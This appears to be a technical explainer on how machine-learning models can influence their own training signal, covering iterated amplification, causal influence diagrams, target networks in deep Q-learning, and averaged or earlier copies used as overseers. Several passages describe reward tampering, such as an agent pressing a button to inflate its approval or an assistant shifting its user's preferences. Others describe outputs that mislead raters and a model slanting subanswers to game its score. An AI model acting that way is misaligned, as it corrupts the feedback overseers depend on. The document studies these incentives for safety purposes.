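# Frozen checkpoints, target networks and decoupled approval: cutting a model's influence on its own training signal

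## How a model comes to influence its own training signal

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its outputs fit a training signal (a set of labels, rewards or approval scores). The model often influences this signal, although textbooks usually treat it as fixed from outside, like the correct caption for a photograph. The overseer, meaning whatever produces the signal (a person, a model, or a person assisted by models), may contain a copy of the model being trained or may react to what that model does. Researchers have several techniques for cutting this influence at different points, some from ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) and some from work on AI safety.

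Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a training method with such a loop at its centre. The method is for questions whose answers a person can neither find nor check unaided. The paper's example is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person H splits this question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost to maintain and which riders it would serve badly. H puts these to copies of a question-answering model X and works out a verdict from their answers. Training then pushes X to give the same verdict without splitting the question. H and the copies of X together make up an *amplified overseer*, written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ or Amplify(X).

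Early on, X answers at random, so H gets no help and the training signal is H's own judgement. Once X has learned to answer easy questions, H can use its answers to get slightly harder questions right. X then learns to answer those, and the process repeats with harder questions. This is how Christiano and colleagues taught models five toy algorithmic tasks without an outside answer key. But if X starts to underestimate maintenance costs, H may not notice. H's verdict will then contain the error, and the next update will train X towards a verdict that X helped to get wrong. Removing X from the overseer would prevent this, but it would also remove the benefit, because X's better subanswers make the verdicts better than H's unaided judgement.

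### Reading incentives off a diagram

Causal influence diagrams are a compact way to draw such loops. Most of the work on them comes from a group at DeepMind around Tom Everitt. Each diagram is a graph of cause and effect without cycles. Some nodes are decision nodes, which represent something the agent chooses, and some are utility nodes, which represent the quantity the agent maximises. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses.

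A causal diagram of this problem needs only three nodes, which are an answer (the decision), a label, and a score (the utility) that compares the two. In ordinary supervised learning, the answer and the label each have an arrow to the score, but no arrow connects them to each other. A photo of a cat remains a photo of a cat whatever the classifier outputs. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with an online system that predicts share prices, where the label is the price after people have traded on the prediction. That adds an arrow from answer to label. If investors trust the system enough, a forecast that a company's shares will be worthless in a week could cause the company to fail, and the forecast would then receive the top score.

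Suppose the company has a 20% chance of failing, and a forecast scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Without the extra arrow, "survives" is the better answer, with an expected score of 0.8 against 0.2 for "fails". With the arrow, suppose that publishing a forecast of failure raises the chance of failure to 95%, while publishing "survives" changes nothing. "Fails" is now the better answer, with an expected score of 0.95 against 0.8, even though the company was as healthy as before.

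Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define this pull precisely, under the name *instrumental control incentive*. Let $U$ be the score and $L$ the label. Write $U_{L_d}$ for the score that would result if the label responded as though the decision had been $d$, while everything else followed the decision actually taken. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the label if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

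$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{L_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}],$$

where $\mathbf{pa}$ is the information available at the decision. In the example the optimal answer is "fails", worth 0.95. Let the company's fate unfold as though the system had published "survives", keep "fails" as the answer to be marked, and the expected score drops to 0.2. Take away the arrow and the label cannot respond to the answer at all, so the two sides are always equal.

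They also proved that a diagram admits such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path leads from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. Here, "admits" means that some choice of numbers produces the incentive. If traders ignore the forecasts, there is no incentive, even though the diagram still has the arrow. This is why Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams to rule out instrumental goals but never to establish them. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If the forecast of failure had raised the risk only to 30%, there would still be an incentive under the definition, but "survives" would remain the best answer.

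Breaking the path at any point is enough. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a question-answering system that flips a coin for each query. On heads, people read the answer but its score is always zero, so the system has no incentive to influence the world. On tails, the answer is scored honestly but nobody reads it, so the system has no way to influence the world.

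Amplification fits less neatly because the influence passes through the training process, which a diagram of a single decision leaves out. In the amplification diagram from Everitt and colleagues' survey of safety frameworks, the helpers are earlier, weaker systems, separate from the one in training. The new system's answers can't affect its own labels, so within one round the setup is as harmless as the cat classifier. But the new system becomes the helper in the next round, and in the original experiments the rounds weren't cleanly separated, because data collection and training ran in parallel.

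### Five routes

An arrow from answer to label also lumps together mechanisms that need different remedies. Five are worth keeping apart.

The *gradient path* exists when the update differentiates through the target. Write $p_\theta$ for a model's prediction and $t_\theta$ for a target that depends on the same weights $\theta$. The squared error $(p_\theta - t_\theta)^2$ has the gradient

$$2\,(p_\theta - t_\theta)(\nabla p_\theta - \nabla t_\theta),$$

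and the $\nabla t_\theta$ term moves the target towards the prediction. An update of this kind could close the gap between X's verdict and H's by changing the subanswers until H agrees with X. Amplification as first built has no such route, because the experimenters recorded question-and-answer pairs and trained X on the record.

Recording the answers does not block the *weight path*, in which current training changes the weights that produce later targets. If X learns to underestimate maintenance costs, its later verdicts will be based on that underestimate.

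In the *action path*, an executed action changes the overseer or the recorded feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates tampering, which means changing the feedback instead of earning it, with an agent that presses a button to add points to its own approval score. A more realistic example from the paper is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating. The assistant could learn behaviour that shifts the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, or that makes the user more willing to give high ratings in general.

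On the *output path*, the output being judged misleads the overseer. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *reward hacking from a causal perspective*, give the example of a summary that sounds credible, misses key points and still gets a good rating. This path is hard to close because an overseer has to look at an output to judge it. A helper model that points out errors makes deception harder, but the model's behaviour still affects the feedback through the rater, and the model now has an incentive to deceive the helper too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, regard this kind of exploitation as a systemic weakness of training on human feedback and related methods. The problem may also compound. Tired overseers tend to approve whatever reads fluently, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and training on those approvals can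 favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which reduce scrutiny further.

The distinction between the action path and the output path matters because asking the overseer about a different action helps with the button but not with a misleading plan. The button adds the same points to whatever the overseer is rating, while a misleading plan earns extra points only for itself.

The last path is the *selection path*, where an outer process keeps the models that later score best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied it in population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Suppose one news recommender in the population happens to drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Its accuracy later rises, so the outer process copies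 it, even if no single update rewarded it for driving those readers away.

### Instability, rewarded influence and sought influence

When people complain that a model influences its own training, they may mean that training is unstable, that training rewards influence, or that the trained model seeks influence. These problems are easy to confuse, and a technique may fix one without fixing the others.

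Training can become unstable even when no behaviour earns a higher score. Suppose that when X's answer is $w$, the overseer's answer is $aw + b$, and each round of training moves X to the overseer's answer. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, starting from 0, X's answers are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The limit, 2, is a fixed point, meaning an answer that equals the target it produces. A fixed point can still be inaccurate. If the right answer was 3, X and its overseer would still agree on 2 and learning would stop there. With $a = 1.5$ and the same $b$ and starting point, X's answers are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, growing without limit. This problem occurs in deep reinforcement learning when one network supplies both the prediction and the target, and *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the result a "runaway target".

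Training rewards influence when the influence raises a score that the learning algorithm can trace back to the behaviour behind it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick the behaviour up more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. The weight path shows how an incentive can be present without being revealed. Suppose a slightly worse answer today would make tomorrow's question much easier. The essay *Partial Agency* argues, from what it admits are rough intuitions, that ordinary supervised learning does little to reinforce the worse answer. Today's loss penalises that answer, while tomorrow's gain strengthens the parts of the network that exploit the easier question, which may not be the parts that made it easier. The incentive is therefore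 present but mostly hidden, though an outer selection process based only on later scores can reveal it.

Training can be stable even when it rewards an agent for influencing its own training signal. An agent with a button that inflates its approval may converge smoothly on pressing it. Good behaviour so far is also weak evidence that an agent won't tamper later. Tampering takes capability as well as incentive, as Uesato and colleagues point out, so an agent that has not found the button yet may find it when it is more capable.

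Whether a trained model *seeks* influence depends on what drives its behaviour after training. A recommender can learn to serve enraging posts because they got clicks, without representing readers' moods. Conversely, *Partial Agency* allows for a network that gives short-sighted answers throughout training while holding longer-term aims. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that it shares graphical criteria with instrumental control incentives, so an agent cannot intend to cause an outcome if the diagram has no path from its decision to that outcome. Diagrams are of limited help, though, because the proof applies only to the utility they contain. If that utility is the training score and the learned model has come to pursue something else, we can infer little about the model from the proof. The reward-tampering analysis by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues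 explicitly covers only the objective set by training, and leaves aside whether the learned model adopts it.

Scores alone can't show which motive a model has. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats behaviour as the product of cognitive patterns that gain or lose influence through selection, and quite different patterns can do equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a range of related motives plausible.

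### What three of the techniques do

A frozen copy computes targets from saved weights, so changing the current weights doesn't affect the targets until someone replaces the copy. A stop-gradient treats the target as a constant when computing the update, which removes the $\nabla t_\theta$ term above even though the target's value still depends on the model. With decoupled approval, the overseer evaluates an action drawn independently of the one the agent executes, so that training does not reinforce an action for corrupting its own feedback.

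The frozen copy mainly reduces instability. In Q-learning, a network learns to predict future reward partly from its own predictions. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) explains that a frozen copy delays the effect of a weight change on the targets, which makes divergence and oscillation less likely. But a frozen X that underestimates maintenance costs still passes that error on.

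A stop-gradient blocks the reward for influence only where that reward would arrive through the derivative of the target. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show how influence can be rewarded by another route. If an outer search selects learning algorithms by their total loss over an episode, it will favour algorithms that optimise the outcome as well as the prediction, and no stop-gradient blocks that selection.

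Decoupling removes the reward for pressing the button if the button shifts the feedback on every possible query by the same amount. It changes what training reinforces but not what the agent can do, so a model that already seeks high ratings for some other reason can still press the button.

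## Target networks in deep Q-learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the frozen copy a *target network*. DeepMind made it a standard tool in 2015 with the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. DeepMind used it to keep training from diverging, not to stop agents from tampering with their rewards. It is still a good first case because researchers have measured its effects and proved a fair amount about it.

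### Predictions trained on predictions

Q-learning trains an agent to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less because a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 per step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

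The agent can't observe that total when it needs it. After one step it has only the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, so Q-learning fills in the rest with the network's own estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta).$$

The update then moves $Q(s,a;\theta)$ towards $y$, which is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose that in a game, the network's estimate is 20 for the current move, the player scores 1 point, and the network's estimate is 21 for the best next move. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 21 = 21.79$, so the update raises the estimate of 20 a little.

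When an agent stores its estimates in a table, with one entry for each state and action, changing one entry doesn't change the others. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, and two consecutive Atari screens look almost identical. Raising the estimate for one screen therefore tends to raise the estimate for the next, which raises the target, so the gap the update was meant to close remains. This is the runaway target mentioned earlier, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, attributes it to bootstrapping methods typically not minimising any fixed objective.

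The gradient path plays no part in this, because Q-learning already closes it with a stop-gradient. With step size $\alpha$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)\,\nabla Q(s,a;\theta),$$

with no $\nabla y$ term. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual name for this, a *semi-gradient* update.

Differentiating through the target as well would give a true gradient of a loss, but Lee and He (2019) explain in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* that an unbiased estimate of that gradient requires two independent next states from the same starting point. An agent playing a game gets only one. Suppose a move leads with equal probability to a position worth 0 or a position worth 10. With no discounting, the correct value for the move is 5. The average squared error against single outcomes is $(5-p)^2 + 25$ for a prediction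 $p$, where the 25 comes from the spread between the two positions. If the gradient runs through the target, training can reduce that 25 by pulling the two positions' values together, even though their true values differ. A semi-gradient update avoids this but loses the guarantee that comes with descending a loss.

### The delayed copy

A target network is a second set of weights, $\theta^-$, used only for the target:

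$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-).$$

In DQN, training sets $\theta^- \leftarrow \theta$ once every $C$ updates and leaves $\theta^-$ alone in between. Between copies the network is doing ordinary regression on targets that hold still. The other common rule is Polyak averaging,

$$\theta^- \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta^- + \tau\,\theta,$$

which moves the copy a small fraction $\tau$ of the way after every update. At $\tau = 0.01$, the contribution of any old set of weights halves about every 69 updates. Iterated amplification has used an averaged copy too, for its helper models.

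The DQN team tested the target network together with *experience replay*, which stores past moves and trains on random samples of them instead of on the latest ones. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, lists the game scores for all four combinations:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
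| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

The target network raised the score in every game, with or without replay. When added to replay, it produced gains ranging from about 20% in Enduro to a factor of 3.5 in Seaquest. Replay alone helped more than the target network alone in every game except Seaquest. Each figure is the best average score that a variant reached within 10 million frames at any of three learning rates, so the table shows how well an agent could do with some tuning, but not how often training went wrong. The team had also chosen DQN's other settings based partly on three of these five games, which probably gave the full version an advantage.

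### Two states and one weight

It is easier to see whether a target network prevents divergence in a much smaller problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses one from a 1997 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The problem has two states, and the first leads to the second. Every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The model has a single weight $w$ and estimates these values as $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, so $w = 0$ is exactly right.

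Now train on the first state only. The prediction is $w$ and the target is $\gamma \cdot 2w$, so the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)w.$$

When $2\gamma$ is above 1, each update pushes $w$ further from 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is nearly twice the prediction, and raising $w$ to close the gap raises the target by almost twice as much as the prediction.

With a target network, the target stays at $2\gamma w^-$ until the next copy. After $k$ updates,

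$$w = w^-\big[\,1 + (2\gamma - 1)\big(1 - (1-\alpha)^k\big)\big].$$

For a step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the second factor inside the bracket is always positive, so the sign of $2\gamma - 1$ determines whether $w$ grows or shrinks, whatever the value of $k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each copy multiplies $w$ by a factor between 1 and 1.98. Waiting longer between copies only lets the regression get closer to a bad target.

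Starting from $w = 1$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight after 100 updates is:

| | No target network | Copy every 10 updates | Copy every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.99$ | about 11,500 | 139 | 1.98 |
| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The factor of 1.98 brings that weight to about 926 after 1,000 updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues make the general point that the weights still diverge and the copying period only slows the divergence. A Polyak copy doesn't prevent the divergence at $\gamma = 0.99$ either. Training pulls $w$ towards 1.98 times the copy while the copy moves towards $w$, so both keep rising. At $\gamma = 0.4$, all three versions move towards the correct answer, but the target network slows that down too.

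The example depends on never training on the second state. An agent that trained on states as often as it visited them would update the second state several times for each update of the first, and $w$ would go to 0. *Off-policy* learning means training on a different mix of states or actions from the one that the policy being evaluated would produce. Off-policy learning, bootstrapping and a model that generalises between states together form what Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the "deadly triad". DQN has all three, and replay makes it more off-policy because the stored moves come from a mixture of older policies.

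The result also depends on the model's rigidity. If the values are $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, and training can adjust $u$ as well as $w$, the values first rise sharply and then settle at 0. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw something similar when they trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100, and they counted a run as "soft-diverging" if any estimate exceeded that bound. No estimate became infinite, and many that passed a million later fell back below 100.

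Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 61% of runs, by far the highest rate. Part of that comes from the maximum in the target, which tends to select whichever action the network overrates. To separate this from the effect of the delayed copy, the researchers compared two methods that both use one network to choose the next action and the other to value it. When the current network supplied the value, 33% of runs soft-diverged. When the delayed copy supplied it, about 10% did. This is better evidence for the target network than the game scores, because it measures instability directly and isolates the effect of the delay. Even with the delayed copy supplying the value, the rate rose from 2% to 23% as the researchers made replay favour surprising transitions more heavily, which pushed training further off-policy.

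### When convergence is provable

Most proofs about target networks concern temporal-difference (TD) learning of the value of a fixed policy. This is easier than DQN's task because the target contains no maximum and the behaviour that generates the data doesn't change as the estimates improve.

Lee and He proved that the averaged version converges with probability one, as does a symmetric version in which two networks supply targets for each other. For periodic copying, they bounded the error after a finite number of samples. All three results assume a linear model and independent samples, with states drawn as often as the policy visits them in the long run. The first two also require step sizes that shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. The sampling assumption excludes the two-state trap. Ordinary TD learning already converges with linear models and on-policy data, so the theorems show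 that a target network preserves convergence in that setting, but not that it can produce convergence where ordinary TD learning diverges. In Lee and He's simulations, the target-based versions started more slowly but ended with smaller errors and less variance.

They converge to a fixed point that differs slightly from the true values. It is a function that you get back after applying the target formula to every state and replacing the result with the closest function the model can represent. Such a function solves the *projected Bellman equation*. A model without the right features can converge to this solution and still be wrong, like the model and overseer who agreed on 2 when the answer was 3.

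The off-policy case is harder, and Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) have the most informative results on it, in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. They allow nonlinear models and find that if step sizes shrink towards zero, a periodically copied target network makes no difference to whether learning is stable in the long run. This makes sense because the weights then hardly move between copies, so the copy is never far out of date.

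With a fixed step size, a target network can make training converge where it would otherwise diverge. The estimates approach the fixed point, up to some remaining noise, if training makes enough updates between copies and two main conditions hold. First, the regression loss between copies must curve upwards in every direction, and the step size must be small enough for that curvature. Second, if training ran to completion before every copy, each new copy would have to be closer to the fixed point than the last.

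Fellows and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem on which off-policy TD learning is known to diverge. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 0.01, the weights diverged when they were copied to the target network after every update. They diverged more slowly when copied every 5 or 10 updates, and converged with 500 or more updates between copies.

Training to completion before each target update works on Baird's problem but fails on the two-state problem. With two states, it multiplies the weight by exactly $2\gamma$, so the second condition becomes $2\gamma < 1$, and learning was already stable in that case without a target network. Baird's problem has more weights, and the completed regression can bring them closer to the solution even when a single TD step moves them away.

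Fellows and colleagues also prove that suitable regularising terms can always satisfy the second condition without moving the fixed point, and conclude that tuning the step size and copying interval is enough "regardless of the MDP" (the environment). The two-state problem is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Their regularisers don't change the quantity $2\gamma - 1$, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the only ones that meet the second condition break the first, because they make each update move $w$ away from its target. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) instead changes the target network's update for linear models, adding two projections (steps that return weights to a permitted set) to the Polyak rule. Its guarantee applies to this modified algorithm, which DQN doesn't use.

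Kang (2026) argues in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that target networks "stabilize the trajectory" of the updates "but do not change their destination". Kang is writing about recovering an expert's goals from recorded decisions, but the argument also applies to ordinary value learning. If training runs to completion before each copy to the target network, the procedure is equivalent to a long-established method that solves a series of regressions. If this method converges, it converges to the projected fixed point, but with a linear model and off-policy data it may not converge at all. With neural networks, each regression can have several solutions, and convergence then requires assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

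None of these results covers DQN as people run it, with a maximum in the target, a deep network and a policy that changes throughout training. Parr's November 2025 lecture slides, *DQN and Atari Games*, still list the lack of any stability or performance guarantee among the lessons of DQN.

### Whether a separate copy is still needed

Even in 2020, some problems didn't need a target network. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) tested Q-learning with the target network copied every 4, 64 and 256 updates, and on its domains Q-learning did well without a target network and worse with one. This can happen because stale targets slow learning and bring no benefit if it wouldn't diverge anyway, as at $\gamma = 0.4$ in the two-state table.

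Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, argue that the target network acts as a hidden, inflexible regulariser. They replaced it with an explicit penalty of tunable strength on the network's outputs and got better performance from less data. Kang would go further and drop bootstrapping altogether, at least for learning from recorded data, and instead directly minimise the error in the value equation, with a correction for the spread term described earlier.

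Target networks are still taught. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on current methods, presents them under the heading "slowing down the moving target". That description seems about right. Under it, target networks are an engineering choice, useful when fast-moving targets cause trouble and replaceable by other stabilisers.

### The incentive to influence rewards

Even if training with a target network worked perfectly and the Q-network converged to the true values, an agent that could tamper with its rewards would still have an incentive to do so.

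Suppose an agent earns a recorded reward of 1 for each step of honest work. It can instead spend one step pressing a button, which earns nothing immediately but raises the recorded reward for every later step of work to 2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, working forever has a discounted return of 100, while pressing the button first and then working has a return of $0.99 \times 200 = 198$. The correct Q-function therefore ranks pressing the button higher, and a target network helps the agent learn that function.

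The delay hardly matters. Start all estimates at 0, and suppose that the agent has tried the button and that training fits the targets exactly before each copy. This is how the estimates develop:

| Round of training | Work now | Press the button now | Work after pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 3.94 | 5.94 |

By the third round the agent prefers the button. Van Hasselt and colleagues copied the weights every 2,500 agent steps in their Atari runs, so three rounds would take 7,500 steps at that rate. The frozen copy passes the payoff back one round at a time from the later states to the button, as accurately as current weights would.

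Of the five routes, only the gradient path is closed, and the semi-gradient update closes it with or without a target network. The weight path is open with a delay, since current errors enter the targets at the next copy. The action path is fully open, as the button example shows. The output path hardly arises in Atari, because the game's program computes the score and there is no overseer to persuade. If a person supplied the reward $r$, a misleading output could still raise it, because the target network replaces only the second term of $y$. Freezing a copy doesn't affect the selection path either. The DQN comparison included mild outer selection, since the team reported the best of three learning rates by score, and a learning rate whose score was inflated by tampering would have been selected.

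The discount factor affects the incentive far more than the copy does. At $\gamma = 0.4$, honest work is worth 1.67 and pressing the button first is worth only 1.33, so the agent leaves the button alone. If each later step counted as 3, pressing would be worth 2 and the agent would press the button again. The agent ignores later rewards completely only at $\gamma = 0$. The target is then just $r$, so a target network has no prediction to stabilise, and the agent can no longer learn to give up a point now for ten points later.

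## Iterated amplification with an averaged or earlier copy of the model

In Q-learning, a target network supplies only part of each target, and the rest is a reward from the game. Iterated amplification has no such reward. Its whole training signal is the verdict that H builds from the answers of the copies of X, so errors in those copies matter more. Researchers have suggested two ways of using a delayed copy to limit these errors. Christiano and colleagues had an averaged copy of X answer H's subquestions, to keep training stable. Two years later, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, proposed that a person assisted by an earlier version of the model should inspect the current one for dangerous behaviour.

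### How the 2018 experiments ran

Four processes ran in parallel:

1. Sample a question, let H answer it with help from X, and store the transcript, which contains every subquestion and subanswer as well as H's final answer.
2. Train a second model, H′, to predict H's decisions in those transcripts.
3. Sample more questions, answer them with H′ in place of H, and store each question with its answer.
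4. Train X to give the stored answers.

H′ does most of the work that H would otherwise do. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which takes far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions. But it has to keep learning, because X's subanswers change as X improves and H′ has to predict how H would react to the new ones. The overseer in the third process therefore contains two learned models that both keep changing.

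In these experiments, H was a hand-written program, not a person. In each of the five tasks, X received a set of facts, such as the edges of a graph, and had to answer questions about them. H could look up single facts without error and passed the harder subquestions to X.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after a permutation acts on it $k$ times? | Do half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
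| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition, then evaluate its two inputs | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this vertex? | Find a vertex on the way to the label, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one vertex from another? | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |
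| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill one gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The baseline, ordinary supervised learning on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification used no correct answers to the questions themselves, only the calls to H in the table, and X learned all five tasks in almost as few training steps. Each question took about twice as much computation, because producing one stored answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, which is about as much work as training on that answer the ten or so times it is used.

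So a model can improve itself in this way when the splitting is reliable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments give no evidence about whether people can split real questions that reliably.

During training, task size increased one step at a time from 8 to 64, whenever X matched at least 85% of the stored answers. This rule measures agreement with the overseer, so X could satisfy it even if both were wrong. The experimenters would have noticed, because they had an answer key for the final comparison, but nobody has an answer key for the questions amplification is meant for.

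How far an error spreads depends on how H splits the question. In permutation powering, H can work out squares and cubes without help, and every higher power depends only on lower ones, so errors in higher powers never affect the squares and cubes. Suppose X gets 99% of squares and cubes right and copies its overseer perfectly on higher powers. Each higher power needs two correct subanswers, so if errors are independent, accuracy falls to 98% for powers 4 to 7, 96% for 8 to 15, 92% for 16 to 31 and 85% for 32 to 63.

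In the shortest-path task, X's training target depends on X's own estimates, as in Q-learning. H computes the distance to a destination as 1 plus the remaining distance from the next vertex, and X supplies that remaining distance. When H has to find the next vertex, it first queries X with the same question. It then compares X's suggestion with an alternative, sometimes a random neighbour, and uses X's distance estimates to choose between them. The lookups limit how far X's estimates can drift. H checks that a suggested vertex is a neighbour, returns 1 when the two vertices are directly linked, and returns a question mark instead of a distance if the suggestion fails the check.

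### A copy averaged over 1,000 batches

When the third process called X, it used a Polyak average of X's weights over a horizon of 1,000 batches. Christiano and colleagues liken this to a target network. They report that early experiments suggested averaging made training more stable, and that it didn't materially slow learning. They give no other evidence, such as a comparison of runs with and without averaging, so we can't tell how much it helped, on which tasks, or whether 1,000 batches worked better than 100 or 10,000.

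The lag is easy to work out, at least. A horizon of 1,000 batches means $\tau = 0.001$ in the Polyak rule. If X's weights change and then stay changed, the new weights' share of the average after $n$ batches is

$$1 - 0.999^n,$$

which is about 10% after 100 batches, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. (These are shares of the weights. A network's answers don't change in proportion to its weights, so the copy's answers need not be 63% of the way from old to new.)

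The runs lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, so the horizon was at most 1% of training. An error that X picks up and unlearns within 20 batches never makes up more than 2% of the copy. A lasting error, such as a habit of underestimating maintenance costs, is almost fully present in the copy after 3,000 batches and influences the targets for the rest of the run. Averaging therefore works much better against noise than against bias.

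### When one model plays both parts

In their influence diagram for amplification, Everitt and colleagues keep the helper, $X_k$, separate from the system in training, $X_{k+1}$, so the new system can't influence its own label. They could have drawn the earlier systems as agents with their own scores, but didn't because this made the diagram complicated and, in their view, taught them little more.

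In the 2018 experiments, a single, continually trained X played both parts, separated only by the averaging. This adds two paths by which X can influence its own training signal. The first runs through X's weights and is delayed by the averaging. The second is shorter and needs no weight update, because X's answer to a subquestion influences H's verdict on the larger question, and X then has to predict that verdict.

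Supervised training scores each answer only against its own target, so X does not improve its score by giving a subanswer that makes the larger verdict easier to predict. But the shorter path would give X a reason to slant its subanswers if it had come to optimize for its scores on other questions too, a possibility Hubinger mentions in a footnote. He calls a model *myopic* if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what an ideal overseer would answer, and non-myopic if it chooses by the output's consequences. A non-myopic X might simplify its answers so that the person consulting it is easier to predict.

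Suppose H asks X to compare the maintenance costs of the two transit designs. If X gives a detailed comparison, H weighs the costs against several other factors and reaches a verdict that X predicts correctly 70% of the time. If X replies that the costs are about equal, H picks the design that is cheaper to build, which X predicts correctly 95% of the time. X therefore scores better by giving the uninformative reply, even though it makes H's verdict worse. This is why Hubinger thinks enforcing myopia could make amplification more useful as well as safer. Averaging doesn't help here, since the averaged copy will give the same uninformative reply once the habit has lasted a few thousand batches.

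OpenAI's follow-up, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), shows one way to keep such a reward out of training. The researchers trained a GPT-3 model to summarise short passages, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. They first tried separate models for the lowest two levels, but a single model worked better. Each summary was its own episode, and no reward passed from one level to another, so training never rewarded the model for writing a passage summary that made the chapter summary easier to write.

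The same separation lets mistakes through. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. People judged each higher-level summary only against the summaries it was made from, so they would have rated a chapter summary that repeated this mistake as accurate.

Wu and colleagues also ran into a problem with using another model as the helper. An existing model, usually the best they had, wrote the lower summaries in advance, so the model in training learned to summarise another model's writing but later had to summarise its own. They suspect this made the higher levels harder to train, though they didn't measure the effect. Training on every level did no better than training on the first few passages and the summary directly above them, and the last large model they trained on every level was noticeably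 worse than the one before it.

The averaged copy does little to block the five routes. Storing the answers closes the gradient path with or without averaging. The weight path stays open, but with a delay. The action path hardly arises in the toy tasks, because X's answers change nothing outside the training process. The output path would matter most with a human H, who might believe a plausible but wrong subanswer from an averaged copy as readily as from a current one. Averaging doesn't affect selection between models either.

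### An earlier version as inspector

Hubinger's proposal uses the earlier version differently, to help check the new one. Let $X_i$ be the version after $i$ rounds of training. Training still teaches $X_{i+1}$ to imitate Amplify($X_i$). Whenever the target is about to change, a person working with $X_i$ also examines $X_{i+1}$ for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using inputs chosen to provoke failures and tools for inspecting the network's internals. If $X_{i+1}$ passes, it becomes the helper for the next round.

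According to Hubinger, this guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as any target the model learned to imitate. The reason is that Amplify($X_i$) is both the target that $X_{i+1}$ learned to imitate and the overseer that inspects $X_{i+1}$.

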